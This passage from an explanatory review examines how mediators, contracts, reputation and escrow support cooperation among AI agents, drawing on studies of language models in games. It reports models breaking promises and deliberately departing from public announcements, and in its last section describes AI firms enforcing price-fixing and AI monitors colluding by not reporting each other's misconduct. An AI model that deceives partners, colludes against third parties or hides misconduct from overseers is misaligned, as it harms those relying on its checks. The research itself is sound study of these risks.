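In the three two-player games, mediators averaged 0.77 and contracts 0.78. The public goods game has three players, so someone is more likely not to delegate, and with the mediator used in the proof, one refusal ends cooperation. Mediators proposed by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were also likely to fail in this game.

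Reputation did badly partly because models did not reward good behaviour. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so one defection could easily lead to more. Showing models more of their partners' histories seems to have made things worse.

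Raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% gives players more reason to protect their reputations, but it lowered the models' average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simple form of reputation.

### Contracts among learning agents

Before language models could negotiate, researchers tested contracts on agents that learn by trial and error. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that transfers rewards between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it. In Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if somebody removes waste, the contract transferred reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed.

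Under a contract, an agent commits to a payment before the other agent starts work. Without that commitment, letting agents reward each other whenever they like does not change the equilibria, because a selfish agent has no reason to pay for help it has already received.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger result than the CoopEval theorem. If one agent proposes the contract and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward.

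In experiments with two, four and eight agents, agents trained in the ordinary way found good contracts in simple games but did poorly in Cleanup with larger groups. They were learning which contracts to choose while still learning how to behave under each one, so Christoffersen and colleagues first trained them under random contracts, then taught them which to propose and accept. In the more complex games, this two-stage training nearly always did at least as well as training a single program to control all the agents.

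The researchers designed these contracts by hand, and the agents only chose the size of a payment. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, language models negotiated the terms themselves. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each began with many chips of one colour, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but without a contract they could break these promises. On average, they broke 32% of them, and the rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

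Contracts written as code that carried out the promised payments raised the pair's total reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language were less successful. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with a code contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a contract in ordinary language.

### Who proposes and who gains

A contract that makes everyone better off can still give nearly all the benefit to one side. In Christoffersen and colleagues' proof, the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain. In the TCP game, the first user could offer to sign only if the colleague pays 2 cents up front. If the colleague accepts, they get −1 − 2 = −3, the same as if they refuse, while the first user gets −1 + 2 = 1.

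Letting both sides make proposals doesn't necessarily solve this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the outcome may then be inefficient, because an agent may choose a contract that strengthens its position for when the other agent makes an offer. They suggest limiting the size of transfers, but this can also reduce the total gain. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each side promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma either.

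The language models' contracts were sometimes very unequal. In CoopEval's public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when all defect. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when all cooperate. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

In the board game, the form of the contract affected who gained. When only one player needed help, contracts written in code that committed players to cover each other's moves raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but did not significantly help the stronger player. When players could instead promise points for reaching the goal, in 39% of these games only one player stood to receive any. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured an average of 7.4 more points than they gave up.

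### Payments that agents do not value

The fine in the TCP contract works only if the users care about money and are able to pay. A program whose utility depends only on delay would ignore the fine. The two users don't need comparable utility scales, because each compares the fine with their own cost of choosing C. For example, a user who loses 5 cents per millisecond needs to face a fine of more than 5 cents.

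Sometimes agents have nothing suitable to transfer. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object that its owner is emotionally attached to and that would be worth much less to anyone who received it. A mediator avoids this problem because it needs no payments.

### Committing too early

Agents can also commit before they know enough. The players in the board game agreed on their contracts before making any moves, and the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player when each needed help with two. Agents with contracts in ordinary language proposed fewer than half as many further deals as those with contracts in code. When they turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with contracts in code.

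An early contract can therefore discourage agents from making later deals they still need. But the contracts written in code were just as early and covered about as many squares, so timing was not the only cause.

Simultaneous commitments can be more dangerous, for example if two AIs each commit to demanding 60% of a resource. Mediators and contracts that take effect only when everyone agrees avoid this clash, though the agents may still fail to agree.

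### Identity, escrow and enforcement

These devices all depend on enforcement. A mediator must control the actions of those who delegate to it, and players who submit programs need to know that the published code is what will run. A contract requires someone to observe who broke it and to collect the payment.

Announcements alone are unreliable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models privately plan an action, publicly announce one and then act. When models departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to, and in the most deceptive conditions this was true of over 90% of departures. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round to the last.

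In the board game, a separate language model turned each negotiation into a short structured contract, which both players had to approve. Software then moved the chips automatically, and a player who had promised a chip but could not supply it scored zero. Enforcing the contracts was easy because the software had access to every move.

In real transactions, escrow could remove the need to collect money from an agent that has vanished or run out of funds. Each TCP user could deposit two cents with a third party before installing anything, and a lone defector would lose the deposit to the other user. But the third party would still have to find out which version each user installed.

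Fines, like reputations, depend on lasting identities. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose ways to link agents to the people or companies responsible for them, to certify how agents behave and to help them make commitments. Some companies have begun to build related tools. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records to show what a person has authorised an agent to buy. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain the same year, specifies public registers of agents' identities, their reputations and checks on their work.

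*Institutional AI* proposes a broader system of rules, monitoring, rewards and penalties for groups of agents. The system would use a "governance graph" to specify who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review evidence. It aims to make following the rules each agent's best response, even if the agent's goals differ from those its developer intended.

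### When commitments help agents collude

Commitments that help the parties can harm everyone else. In the two-firm pricing market described earlier, a firm could gain 7.5 per period by undercutting a rival that charged the joint-profit price. A contract that fined undercutting by more than that gain would remove the temptation. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but software that holds deposits could enforce one automatically.

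Duclaux and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI systems that check each other's work. Each may gain by reporting the other's misconduct, yet both may achieve more of their own goals if neither reports. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means collusion against the people relying on the checks. They studied programs that receive only partial information about each other and found that more information increased both how much cooperation was possible in equilibrium and how much survived simulated selection. A developer might therefore publish the code of trading agents so that the agents can rely on each other's commitments, but hide the code of AI monitors from the systems they check.
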